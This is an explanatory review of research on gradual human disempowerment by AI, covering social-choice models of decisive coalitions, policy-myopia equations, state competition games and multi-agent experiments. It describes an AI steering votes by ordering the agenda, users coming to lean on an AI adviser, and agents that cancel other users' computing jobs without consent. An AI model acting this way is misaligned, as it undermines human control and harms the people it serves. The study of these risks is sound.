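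In the autumn of 2026, *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) invited followers of RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes participatory government, to suggest how institutions should change in response to AI. The programme it described began with a coalition of 27 experts from research, technology, government, philanthropy and civil society.

### Can a society be good to its members?

Most of these proposals treat people's values as something institutions should respond to, but institutions also shape those values. Professors, for example, help decide their university's policies, while its promotion rules affect which research they come to care about. Jan Kulveit uses the term hierarchical agency for situations in which a whole and its parts both have aims and influence each other's. He wants a theory that describes both directions of influence.

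Douglas calls the goal a "friendly Leviathan". In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people submit to a powerful sovereign in return for protection. A friendly Leviathan would be a society strong enough to act as a unit but still good for the people in it. Checking that its members are content would not be enough, because a cult can make its members content by changing what they want. The theory would therefore have to distinguish influence that helps people develop from influence that merely makes them useful to the group.

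Existing theories cover parts of the problem. Game theory usually describes players on the same level. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual opinions into a group decision. But the standard versions of both, and of mechanism design, take people's aims as given, so they explain little about a society that changes those aims.

To be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three company directors agree to replace a department with AI only if this is both safe and cheaper. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but not cheaper, and Chloe thinks it is cheaper but not safe. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one, so the board should go ahead. But if they vote directly on the replacement, it fails two to one. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule that treats all members and all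 questions alike can avoid such contradictions in every case.

Work on the more general theory is at an early stage. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists Kulveit and Richard Ngo among the people working on alignment above and below the level of a single AI. One of the few outputs it lists for this area is Ngo's "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency". A scale-free theory would use the same concepts for agents of any size. Krier uses a similar idea from the biologist Michael Levin, in which larger goals emerge from smaller ones without replacing them. He pictures a personal AI delegate that serves its user within the provider's terms, which are in turn limited by the law. This describes the desired result but doesn't explain what would stop a provider or a government from gradually changing what users want.

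### Companies as test cases

Companies provide some practical evidence, because they can pursue aims that few of their members share. Kirthana Singh Khurana's talk in Vancouver treated corporations as test cases for alignment. Lawmakers have tried to keep companies useful to the public through many measures, including directors' duties, compulsory audits, liability for harm and charters that commit a firm to a social purpose.

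OpenAI is a recent example. The company was controlled by a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. If AI systems did most of the work, employees would have less power to resist a board, whether it was enforcing its public mission or abandoning it. Experience with today's companies may therefore be a poor guide to companies that need hardly any employees.

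Reformers also need to know what drives developers' choices about an AI system. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, February 2026) proposes a method for finding out. An institutional logic is a shared set of assumptions about what counts as reasonable, who has authority and which goals are legitimate. A market, for instance, has a different logic from a profession, a family or the state.

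An analyst starts by identifying the main logic behind decisions such as who rates an AI's answers and what guidelines they follow. Buying ratings from a commercial marketplace suggests market logic, while letting a community vote on the answers suggests community logic. The analyst can also count characteristic phrases in the organisation's documents, such as "value for money" or "fairness metrics", or interview people and observe them at work. In later steps, the analyst examines how the logics relate to one another, which existing institutions the AI might disrupt, how organisations respond, and what harms could follow.

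Sarkar and Faik illustrate the method with an AI tutor. Its developer might aim for the most lessons per dollar under market logic, or for a tutor that teachers consider sound under professional logic. Counting phrases is probably the weakest way to tell which logic a developer follows, because a company can write about fairness while basing its decisions on cost. The developer's choices are better evidence, if outsiders can see them.

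Sarkar (also a co-author of the full-stack paper) and Faik argue that studying individuals' values isn't enough, because institutions help form those values. This challenges the moral graph, which starts from interviews with individuals. A pupil who has always used a tutor designed to maximise test scores may sincerely tell an interviewer that scores are what matter. The method could help an analyst notice this, but it gives the developer no reason to change the tutor.

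### If people lose their leverage first

If AI takes over most paid work before any of these institutions exist, a market intermediary could no longer rely on its customers' wages. A government could give people money to spend through the intermediary, but companies would then have more reason to please the government than the customers. A super negotiator would have little to offer people whom nobody needs in a deal. AI delegates would still help someone who owned land that a factory needed, provided the courts enforced that person's title, but they would do little for a tenant next door.

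Democratic representatives would have one advantage, since people don't need money to vote. But the representatives would fail if the officials and companies controlling the machines could ignore the result. Rules for companies have the same weakness, because they work only if companies still obey a court or regulator. An analysis of institutional logics could show that people had lost influence, but they might have no way to act on that finding.

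The order in which people build these institutions therefore matters. Klingefjord and Edelman hope to begin with better markets and move gradually towards an economy in which people do only what they find meaningful. But a contract for good car repairs ends when the customer stops paying. One reader of their proposal suggested that users could jointly own shares in software companies and use their votes to influence the products. If people bought those shares while they still earned wages, they would keep the votes and the income after the wages stopped. They would still need courts to protect their ownership, but so would the other shareholders, which might give some powerful people a reason to defend the same law.

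## Formal models of how people lose collective influence

People would need to know how much leverage they still have to build such institutions before losing it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure it. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. They built their model on social choice theory, the field that produced List and Pettit's result about inconsistent votes.

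### Counting who can decide

A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. On a five-person committee under majority rule, any three members are decisive. Any four are too, but they aren't minimal, because they could lose one member and still win. Five people can form ten groups of three, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

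Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce people's power. An organisation can remove people from a decision (human disenfranchisement) or include AI systems among those who decide (AI enfranchisement), and AI can shape the options that reach the people deciding (agenda control).

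The committees in this table are an illustration and do not come from the RAND report. All of them use majority rule.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Wholly human | Wholly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 people, 2 AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 people, 4 AIs | 4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

Dismissing two of the five people leaves every minimal coalition human, but two people can now decide what used to take three. If the committee instead adds two AIs, people still hold 71% of the seats, but only 14% of the minimal coalitions are wholly human. If it then replaces two of its people with AIs, the remaining three people cannot decide anything without an AI.

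The 14% makes people's position look worse than it is, because any four of the five can still win a vote. But they can no longer settle a matter by three votes to two, since the AIs can join the losing side and win four to three. The count covers who could decide a vote but not how often they would, which depends on how often the people split three to two. If they voted at random, they would split that way in 20 of the 32 possible combinations of votes. If they usually agreed, the AIs would rarely affect the result.

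For the last committee, the count errs in the other direction, overstating people's influence. All but one of its 35 minimal coalitions include a person, but if the four AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, they win every time. An auditor who treated the copies as a single voter with four votes would find just one minimal coalition, consisting of that voter.

That is the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The same committee can therefore look far from the end state or already in it, depending on whether the auditor counts copies separately. A twelve-member jury that must be unanimous also fits the model's description of the end state, because only all twelve together can settle the verdict, so whether a single minimal coalition is a warning sign depends on who its members are.

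### Influence without a vote

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he points out that people would not know about the options an AI had excluded. An AI could also steer a decision without hiding anything, by choosing the order of the votes.

Suppose three ministers must spend a surplus on schools, roads or tax cuts, and an AI plans the meeting at which they vote on two options at a time. The first minister ranks the options in that order. The second prefers roads, then tax cuts, then schools, and the third prefers tax cuts, then schools, then roads. Majorities therefore prefer schools to roads, roads to tax cuts, and tax cuts to schools. If the AI wants schools to win, it schedules roads against tax cuts first. Roads win that vote and then lose to schools. If it wants tax cuts, it starts with schools against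 roads, and tax cuts then beat schools. The AI can get any of the three results even though every minister votes honestly and every minimal winning coalition consists of two people.

Advice can have a similar effect. If each member of the all-human committee of five follows an AI's recommendation half the time and otherwise votes at random, the AI's preferred option will win about 90% of the time, even though all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans.

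*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models how this reliance could grow. In the model, a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. Developers may check before release that no single answer can do much harm, but later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do. The model covers one user and one adviser, so applying it to a committee requires assuming that the members come to rely on the same system, or on systems that give similar advice.

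Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. He cares more about the trend than any single reading, because each act of delegation may be sensible on its own. A falling override rate could mean that officials have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved. One way to tell would be to plant a few bad recommendations and see whether anybody objects. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

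For areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in every decisive coalition. Suppose the committee of three people and four AIs needed at least two people's agreement for any decision. Only 22 of its 35 minimal coalitions would remain. The people could block any decision, but they would still need at least one AI's agreement to make one. A veto also has little effect if the people holding it approve every proposal they receive.

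### Whether people could take the decision back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at a given time from being permanently disempowered, which also requires that people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. For example, if AIs run a committee but an elected parliament can dissolve it, the loss of influence is not permanent.

Boudreaux gives several reasons why they might have none. AIs in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from a large number of organisations would be expensive and complicated. These are plausible additions to the coalition model, but they don't follow from it, because a list of who can decide doesn't show whether anyone else still knows how. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore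 human decision-making, and keep the expertise needed to do so.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that expertise is lost through policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. For example, a health ministry might learn about the world through AI systems designed to hold people's attention. A hospital scandal then reaches the minister long before a report on pandemic preparedness does. The ministry moves its pandemic planners to the scandal, and some of them resign because they can never finish their own work. With fewer experts left, the ministry delegates more decisions to AI, so the remaining staff get less practice. When the public's values change, nobody in the ministry knows how to change the AI's goals to match. Voters still elect governments and ministers still sign budgets,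 but they no longer determine the result.

This is a causal hypothesis, and each step is plausible. Sahoo goes further and calls policy myopia the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment. The support for that claim comes mainly from simulations that assume the mechanism. In the central equation, an institution's capacity *C* to question and change an AI's decisions develops from one year to the next as

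*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − *δD*(*t*) − *αU*(*t*))

where *D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and *U* is 1 if its own capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and never practises therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity a year, and half of it in less than four years. Delegation itself increases as capacity falls and as AI amplifies alarming news.

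With these values, the institution takes 15 to 20 years to reach a threshold beyond which Sahoo considers recovery infeasible. Slower rates of decay give 40 to 50 years and faster ones 8 to 12. All three versions end in the same place, which Sahoo treats as evidence that the result is robust. But the expression in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity cannot rise, whatever the rates. It stays level only if the institution delegates nothing and keeps its staff practised. The equation also doesn't change at the threshold, which Sahoo justifies separately by arguing that human expertise would have to compete for money with highly efficient AI.

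The collapse is no longer inevitable once the model includes the missing term for recruitment and training. Suppose the ministry recruits and trains enough people each year to add 5% of its original capacity. Even if it delegates everything, its capacity settles at about 29% of the original instead of disappearing. If it adds 10% a year, its capacity settles at about 59%. Whether either level is enough depends on where the threshold lies.

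Sahoo also simulates remedies. Formal channels for objecting to AI decisions, and rules that reserve some attention for important problems, delay the threshold from about 18 years to 25. Separate, protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38. A full package would add decisions that people must deliberate on themselves, permanent forums for debating values, and barriers to converting economic power into political power. Capacity recovers under this package, but the equation can't produce a recovery without an added growth term. The simulated years depend on the rates Sahoo assumed and are not forecasts.

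The evidence for those rates is uneven. Some of it concerns a relevant process, such as governments losing skills when they hand work to contractors. But Sahoo cites an article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for the claim that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month, and an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for what organisations lose when key staff change.

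As a historical test, Sahoo sorted US federal spending into prevention and crisis response. After adjustment for inflation, prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a drop from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the percentages only make sense as shares of the roughly $175 billion that Sahoo classified. Emergencies crowding out prevention could explain the decline, but so could a change in politicians' priorities. AI made hardly any of these spending decisions, so the decline can't show what delegation to AI does.

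Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that one country's budget is not enough evidence. The paper suggests better tests, such as measuring how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. It also predicts that a formal right to object could speed up the loss. Officials who can point to an appeals procedure may feel free to delegate more, even if almost every appeal fails.

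### Models in which people can keep their skills

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose their abilities without any crisis when AI does their work for them. The model is based on an analogy with *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Its genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 as its host took over functions the bacterium had once performed. In the model, people remain competent until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then abruptly become dependent. Occasional AI failures help people stay competent because they have to practise when the system is down.

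A hospital could act on this, for example by scheduling days on which doctors work without AI. The paper cites endoscopists who found 21% fewer precancerous growths after losing access to an AI system they had used for 12 weeks. That shows how quickly a skill can fade in one profession, but not that the loss is permanent or that society as a whole has a threshold near 0.85.

MIT has published a summary of a related model in which AI can weaken people's incentive to learn. People who study a subject also add to the general knowledge that others draw on. Very accurate AI makes studying less worthwhile for each person, so general knowledge shrinks, and past a certain level of accuracy this harm outweighs the benefit of good answers. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off. The model also has a possible tipping point, because general knowledge declines unless people keep working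 to maintain it. Unlike Sahoo's equation, both models include conditions under which people stay competent indefinitely, so researchers can investigate whether a real profession meets them.

People might also resist losing influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Customers who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might organise while employers still need them. Jedlička uses the term social singularity for a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating very advanced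 AI.

The criticism applies especially to Sahoo's equation, which has no term for people who notice the decline and reverse it. But adding one would not show that resistance succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's means of resisting to weaken along with their economic role, so the outcome depends on whether people organise faster than they lose those means. Neither Jedlička nor any of these models estimates either speed, so the models can't show how likely people are to lose control.

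### Do rival states have to treat people worse?

A country that protected its prevention budgets and kept people in practice would bear costs that its rivals could avoid. The dispute at the Vancouver workshop was about whether competition would force such a country to give up these policies. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe there.

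According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes began from the premises that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions over time. If competition is intense enough, a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to states that limit their people's welfare. MacInnes distinguished this from harm caused by dangerous technology or malicious people. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier version of the argument, from 2024, in which "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

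Schaeffer found this talk either platitudinous or clearly wrong. Its premises are hard to deny but don't imply that welfare falls, which helps explain that reaction. If healthy, educated citizens make a state stronger, the same selection favours states that look after them. The conclusion that welfare falls also requires assuming that treating people worse brings an advantage.

Levine and Modica reach a similar result with a worked-out model in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*. In their model, societies come into conflict, and more powerful states have the advantage. If outsiders have little influence on these conflicts, one state tends to dominate the rest. In a simple example, the dominant state has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. The result depends on outsiders being weak and on institutions spreading because of power rather than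 welfare.

Liam Patell of GovAI, a policy research organisation, replied to MacInnes in the next talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell used evolutionary game theory, the study of how successful strategies spread, to argue that competition can leave citizens' welfare intact under certain conditions, for example if only two states compete.

An invented game, which is not MacInnes's or Patell's own model, shows how both conclusions can arise. Each of two states either keeps its welfare programmes or cuts them to buy weapons. If both keep them, each earns 4. If only one cuts, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both cut, each earns 2. The state that cuts alone gains territory but earns less than 4 because it loses trade and its workforce becomes sicker and less skilled. When both states keep their programmes, neither gains by cutting alone, so welfare survives in equilibrium.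 Both states cutting is also an equilibrium, since a state that restored its programmes alone would fall from 2 to 0.

The first equilibrium assumes that each government cares about its own result, but selection may instead depend on which state is ahead. The state that cuts has 3 while its rival has 0. If strong states absorb weak ones, or others copy the leader, cutting spreads even though both states were better off before. This is the kind of outcome MacInnes describes, and it arises here without any change to the payoffs.

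The number of states can also matter. Suppose a state that keeps its welfare programmes earns 4 if no rival cuts and 0 otherwise. A state that cuts earns 3 if it is the only one and 2 otherwise. Keeping the programmes is then worthwhile only if the chance that no rival cuts is above two thirds. If each rival is 90% likely to keep its programmes, a state with one rival should keep its own. With four rivals, the chance that none cuts falls to about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold, and all five states have reason to cut.

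AI would change the payoffs. In this game, a state that cuts alone earns only 3, partly because it still needs healthy, skilled workers. If machines did the work and fought the wars, it might earn 5. Cutting would then be the better choice even for a state that was certain its only rival would not cut, unless the rival could punish it later, as in the repeated games that Millidge discussed.

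## Simulations and experiments with language models

Nobody knows the real payoffs in a game like that one, and they cannot be worked out from a formal model. Some researchers have therefore used the historical record to test a forecasting method. Others have run experiments on groups of language models, in which they can change one condition and observe the effect.

### A model that stops in 1930

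Duvenaud wanted a way of forecasting that doesn't require choosing the right statistic in advance. He told Wiblin that the share of people in work, for example, might turn out to be the wrong thing to ask about, whereas a newspaper headline can cover whatever has become important. The back-test he planned with Radford therefore uses headlines. Researchers would tune a method on headlines from 1940, using a model whose training data ends in 1930, and then try it on a current model.

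The scoring needs no human judge, because a language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Researchers usually convert this probability into bits of surprise. A 50-character headline with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ has a surprise of 60 bits, or 1.2 bits per character. If a better method reduces this to 50 bits, the headline is 1,024 times as probable. But a method that only made the model write more like a 1940 newspaper would also reduce the surprise. A fairer test might check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Germany invades France" than to "France invades Germany".

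In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. As a first test, they measured the model's surprisal, which is higher for text the model rates as less probable, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprisal rises for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

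We would expect this pattern if forecasts get worse further into the future, but unfamiliar words such as "Sputnik" would also produce it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several historical models on 2,344 events and reports that surprise starts to rise around their cutoff dates, in some cases shortly before. Events before the cutoff don't need forecasting, so part of the rise must have another cause, perhaps that people had not yet written much about recent events.

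A bigger problem for the 1940 test is that talkie has already learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, according to Levine and colleagues. Later text can slip into the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. If a model was trained on text about the war, the high probability it gives to a headline about the war isn't a forecast. Cleaner data is hard to get. Models learn only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones, and newer AI transcribers, though more accurate, tend to insert modern facts.

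Anyone can download talkie, its conversational version, and a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hoped that the group would also release the training data. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticises the forecasting claims for lacking the evidence other researchers need to reproduce them. That criticism of the chart is reasonable, although Levine and colleagues called it an early attempt. They hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer, but by late 2026 they do not appear to have done so, or to have published a forecasting method tuned on 1940 headlines or any forecast for 2035. They have built the historical model, though some later information leaked into it, and have begun scoring it against later events.

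Even a model that had seen no text from after its cutoff date would give researchers few independent tests. For example, thousands of headlines from 1940 all come from one decade, and many concern the same war. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies economic forecasts by dated models and concludes that comparisons of accuracy have little statistical power at the sample sizes available in macroeconomics. More cutoff dates would help, and *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, but they cannot yet test a forecast two decades ahead.

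The back-test also assumes that a method that helps a weak model will help a strong one. When Levine and colleagues gave their historical models a few examples of computer code, the models' only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. A prompt that helps such a model think about 1940 might be useless to a current one. Researchers could check the method on recent events, but *Hindcast* (2026) points out that an event that happens after this year's models are trained will be in the training data of next year's. They would have to repeat the check on newer events with every new model.

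### When a chatbot repeats its users' beliefs

Duvenaud was also enthusiastic about small simulated villages and economies, although he called them "ridiculously oversimplified". He hoped they would show what drives cultural change and when social arrangements are stable. Douglas had similar hopes when he asked for simulations in his project list. The work Tianyi Qiu presented in Vancouver is the closest the workshops have come to such simulations.

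In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether a feedback loop between people and chatbots could permanently establish a false belief. In this loop, people tell a chatbot what they think, developers train the next version on what people say, and the chatbot repeats those views to people who take them for independent confirmation. They don't cite the gradual disempowerment paper, but their question falls under its argument about culture.

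In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how dangerous a drug is. Each person makes a new, imperfect measurement every round and also reads the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

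(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

and always does if the product is 1 or less.

The product is the factor by which confidence grows each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back. Evidence from measurements accumulates at a steady rate, but above the threshold the confidence added by this loop grows exponentially. Chance errors in the first few measurements then outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

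If each user keeps the same weight however many others there are, this formula makes lock-in look almost unavoidable for a chatbot with 100 million users. If instead the AI averages its users' beliefs, so that the weights add up to 1, the product is *λ*₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows. They also mention fact-checking and the AI's own sources of knowledge, either of which could break the loop.

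They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. An "authority", played by the same model, summarized all the opinions, and the copies updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four subjects, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, opinions that initially averaged close to 0.5 were tightly bunched around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

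The simulation shows that opinions expressed in ordinary language can converge in this way. It is weaker evidence about people, because the copies share one model's habits, were instructed to defer to the authority, and never received new evidence that might have changed their opinions.

For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches. They measured diversity by the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0 if the two concepts are always identical, 0.5 if their smallest shared branch always has 1,000 concepts, and 1 if it is always the whole tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5%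 of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger result is that the trend in diversity turned suddenly downward on each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, which gradual changes would not easily explain. Other measures of diversity mostly gave similar results. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

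A new version of a chatbot can differ from the old one in more than having learned from more recent users. It may write differently or be better at certain tasks, and either could change what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People who type about fewer subjects have not necessarily narrowed their beliefs, and a year of data can't show that a change is irreversible. The researchers suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen people. That would isolate the chatbot's influence on its users, which is half of the feedback loop between them.

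### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 bear on another part of the disempowerment argument, the claim that systems can produce a bad result together even when each serves its operator well. Neither cites the January 2025 paper, though both cite "Multi-agent risks from advanced AI", a 2025 report that Kulveit co-wrote. Both studies grew out of practical problems with AI agents, so their results are largely independent evidence.

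Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two arrangements, one in which each user has their own agent and one in which a single agent, the coordinator, serves all users. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models. In the first setting, researchers' agents share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers' agents compete to get fixes into a piece of software before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and in the fourth, personal assistants arrange a joint food order or trip. The table gives results for two Anthropic models in the first three settings, where the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value that each arrangement achieved. The third shows how often an urgent patient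 got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the patient who was displaced.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

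Many agents did nothing with the computing budget. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models instead intervened too much, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall.

In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases on a platform that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran the cases without that change. At the clinic, many agents offered patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine visit. Clearer instructions raised the success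 rate of separate Opus 5 agents to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

Krier proposes giving everyone an AI delegate and expects these delegates to find deals that people would miss. In these results, however, even agents with compatible requests often failed to find a compromise that one agent could see, usually because they coordinated poorly. Better rules or more capable models may fix that. But in the disempowerment argument, firms replace people because it is profitable, and they would continue to do so however well their agents coordinated.

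A society that let one coordinating agent allocate everything might waste less, but whoever controlled that agent would have great power over everyone else. Rules for separate agents avoid this problem, so the clinic result is more encouraging for people who want to keep power dispersed. However, somebody still has to write the rules and get every agent to follow them.

### Good agents in a careless team

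In the second study, the agents all work for the same organisation. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and sending a patient home costs $500. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 brings the average cost to $1,445. To stay within the budget, the software could treat at most 14 patients, so at least half of those with sepsis would go home untreated. The agents knew both targets and had to choose between them.

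Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the software was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models, and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone therefore gives little idea of how a team of its copies will behave, and more capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

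Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tried the complete program, noticed that it failed to detect sick patients, and attempted a repair. Teams did all three less often. On average, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team, but the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. The model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

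The attempted remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the teams themselves. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams did best when one agent had authority over the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote down what safety required. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. A similar arrangement helped teams writing consulting proposals, some for unethical clients.

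Kulveit and colleagues argue that well-behaved systems don't guarantee a well-behaved institution, and the sepsis teams are a small, measurable example. Each programmer did its assigned part, but patients went untreated because nobody was responsible for the whole. These teams had a manager who could appoint a safety lead and outside researchers who wanted the lead to succeed, whereas a civilisation has no such manager. Under the disempowerment argument, a company that appointed a safety lead with real authority might also lose business to one that didn't, and none of the teams faced that kind of competition.

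### From sixteen agents to a society

Cost limits how large these experiments can be. Running all 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release takes about 3.4 billion tokens for a single pass with separate Opus 5 agents. Their largest groups had 52 agents. Qiu and colleagues had 100, but used a small, cheap model. Researchers can therefore have many simple agents or a few capable ones. Because different models failed in different ways, researchers cannot assume that cheap agents will behave like better ones.

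Larger groups did worse with the computing budget, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate this to a million agents, because human societies of that size have courts, prices and specialised officials, which a group of sixteen strangers has no time to develop. Most experiments last for a single task, so agents that behave badly don't lose customers and successful groups don't grow. Copies of one model also share blind spots, whereas agents from different companies might correct one another or come into conflict more often.

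Some groups of AI agents seem to get stuck in bad arrangements, as Douglas suspected. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents kept underusing a resource even though they all had evidence that more was available. In a society, somebody who noticed the waste could profit by using the spare capacity, or campaign to change the rules. An experiment without those options can exaggerate how hard it is to escape a bad arrangement.

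The findings most likely to carry over to societies are those that don't depend on scale. The sepsis teams refute the claim that aligned agents always make an aligned group, because one counterexample is enough. It is much harder to learn from such groups how often or how quickly societies will fail.

No one in these experiments has a reason to replace people. A closer test of the disempowerment argument could let simulated firms choose how often to consult agents that play workers and citizens, in a market that rewards speed. Firms that fell behind would shrink, and researchers would record how often decisions still followed the citizens' wishes. The result would depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, as it does in the game with two states, but they could vary those payoffs to find out how large a disadvantage consultation has to become before firms give it up.

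## Measurements of disempowerment in AI use and in society

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that real people are losing one kind of influence, which experiments with simulated firms and citizens can't show. They studied 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original gradual disempowerment paper, supervised the study.

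### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

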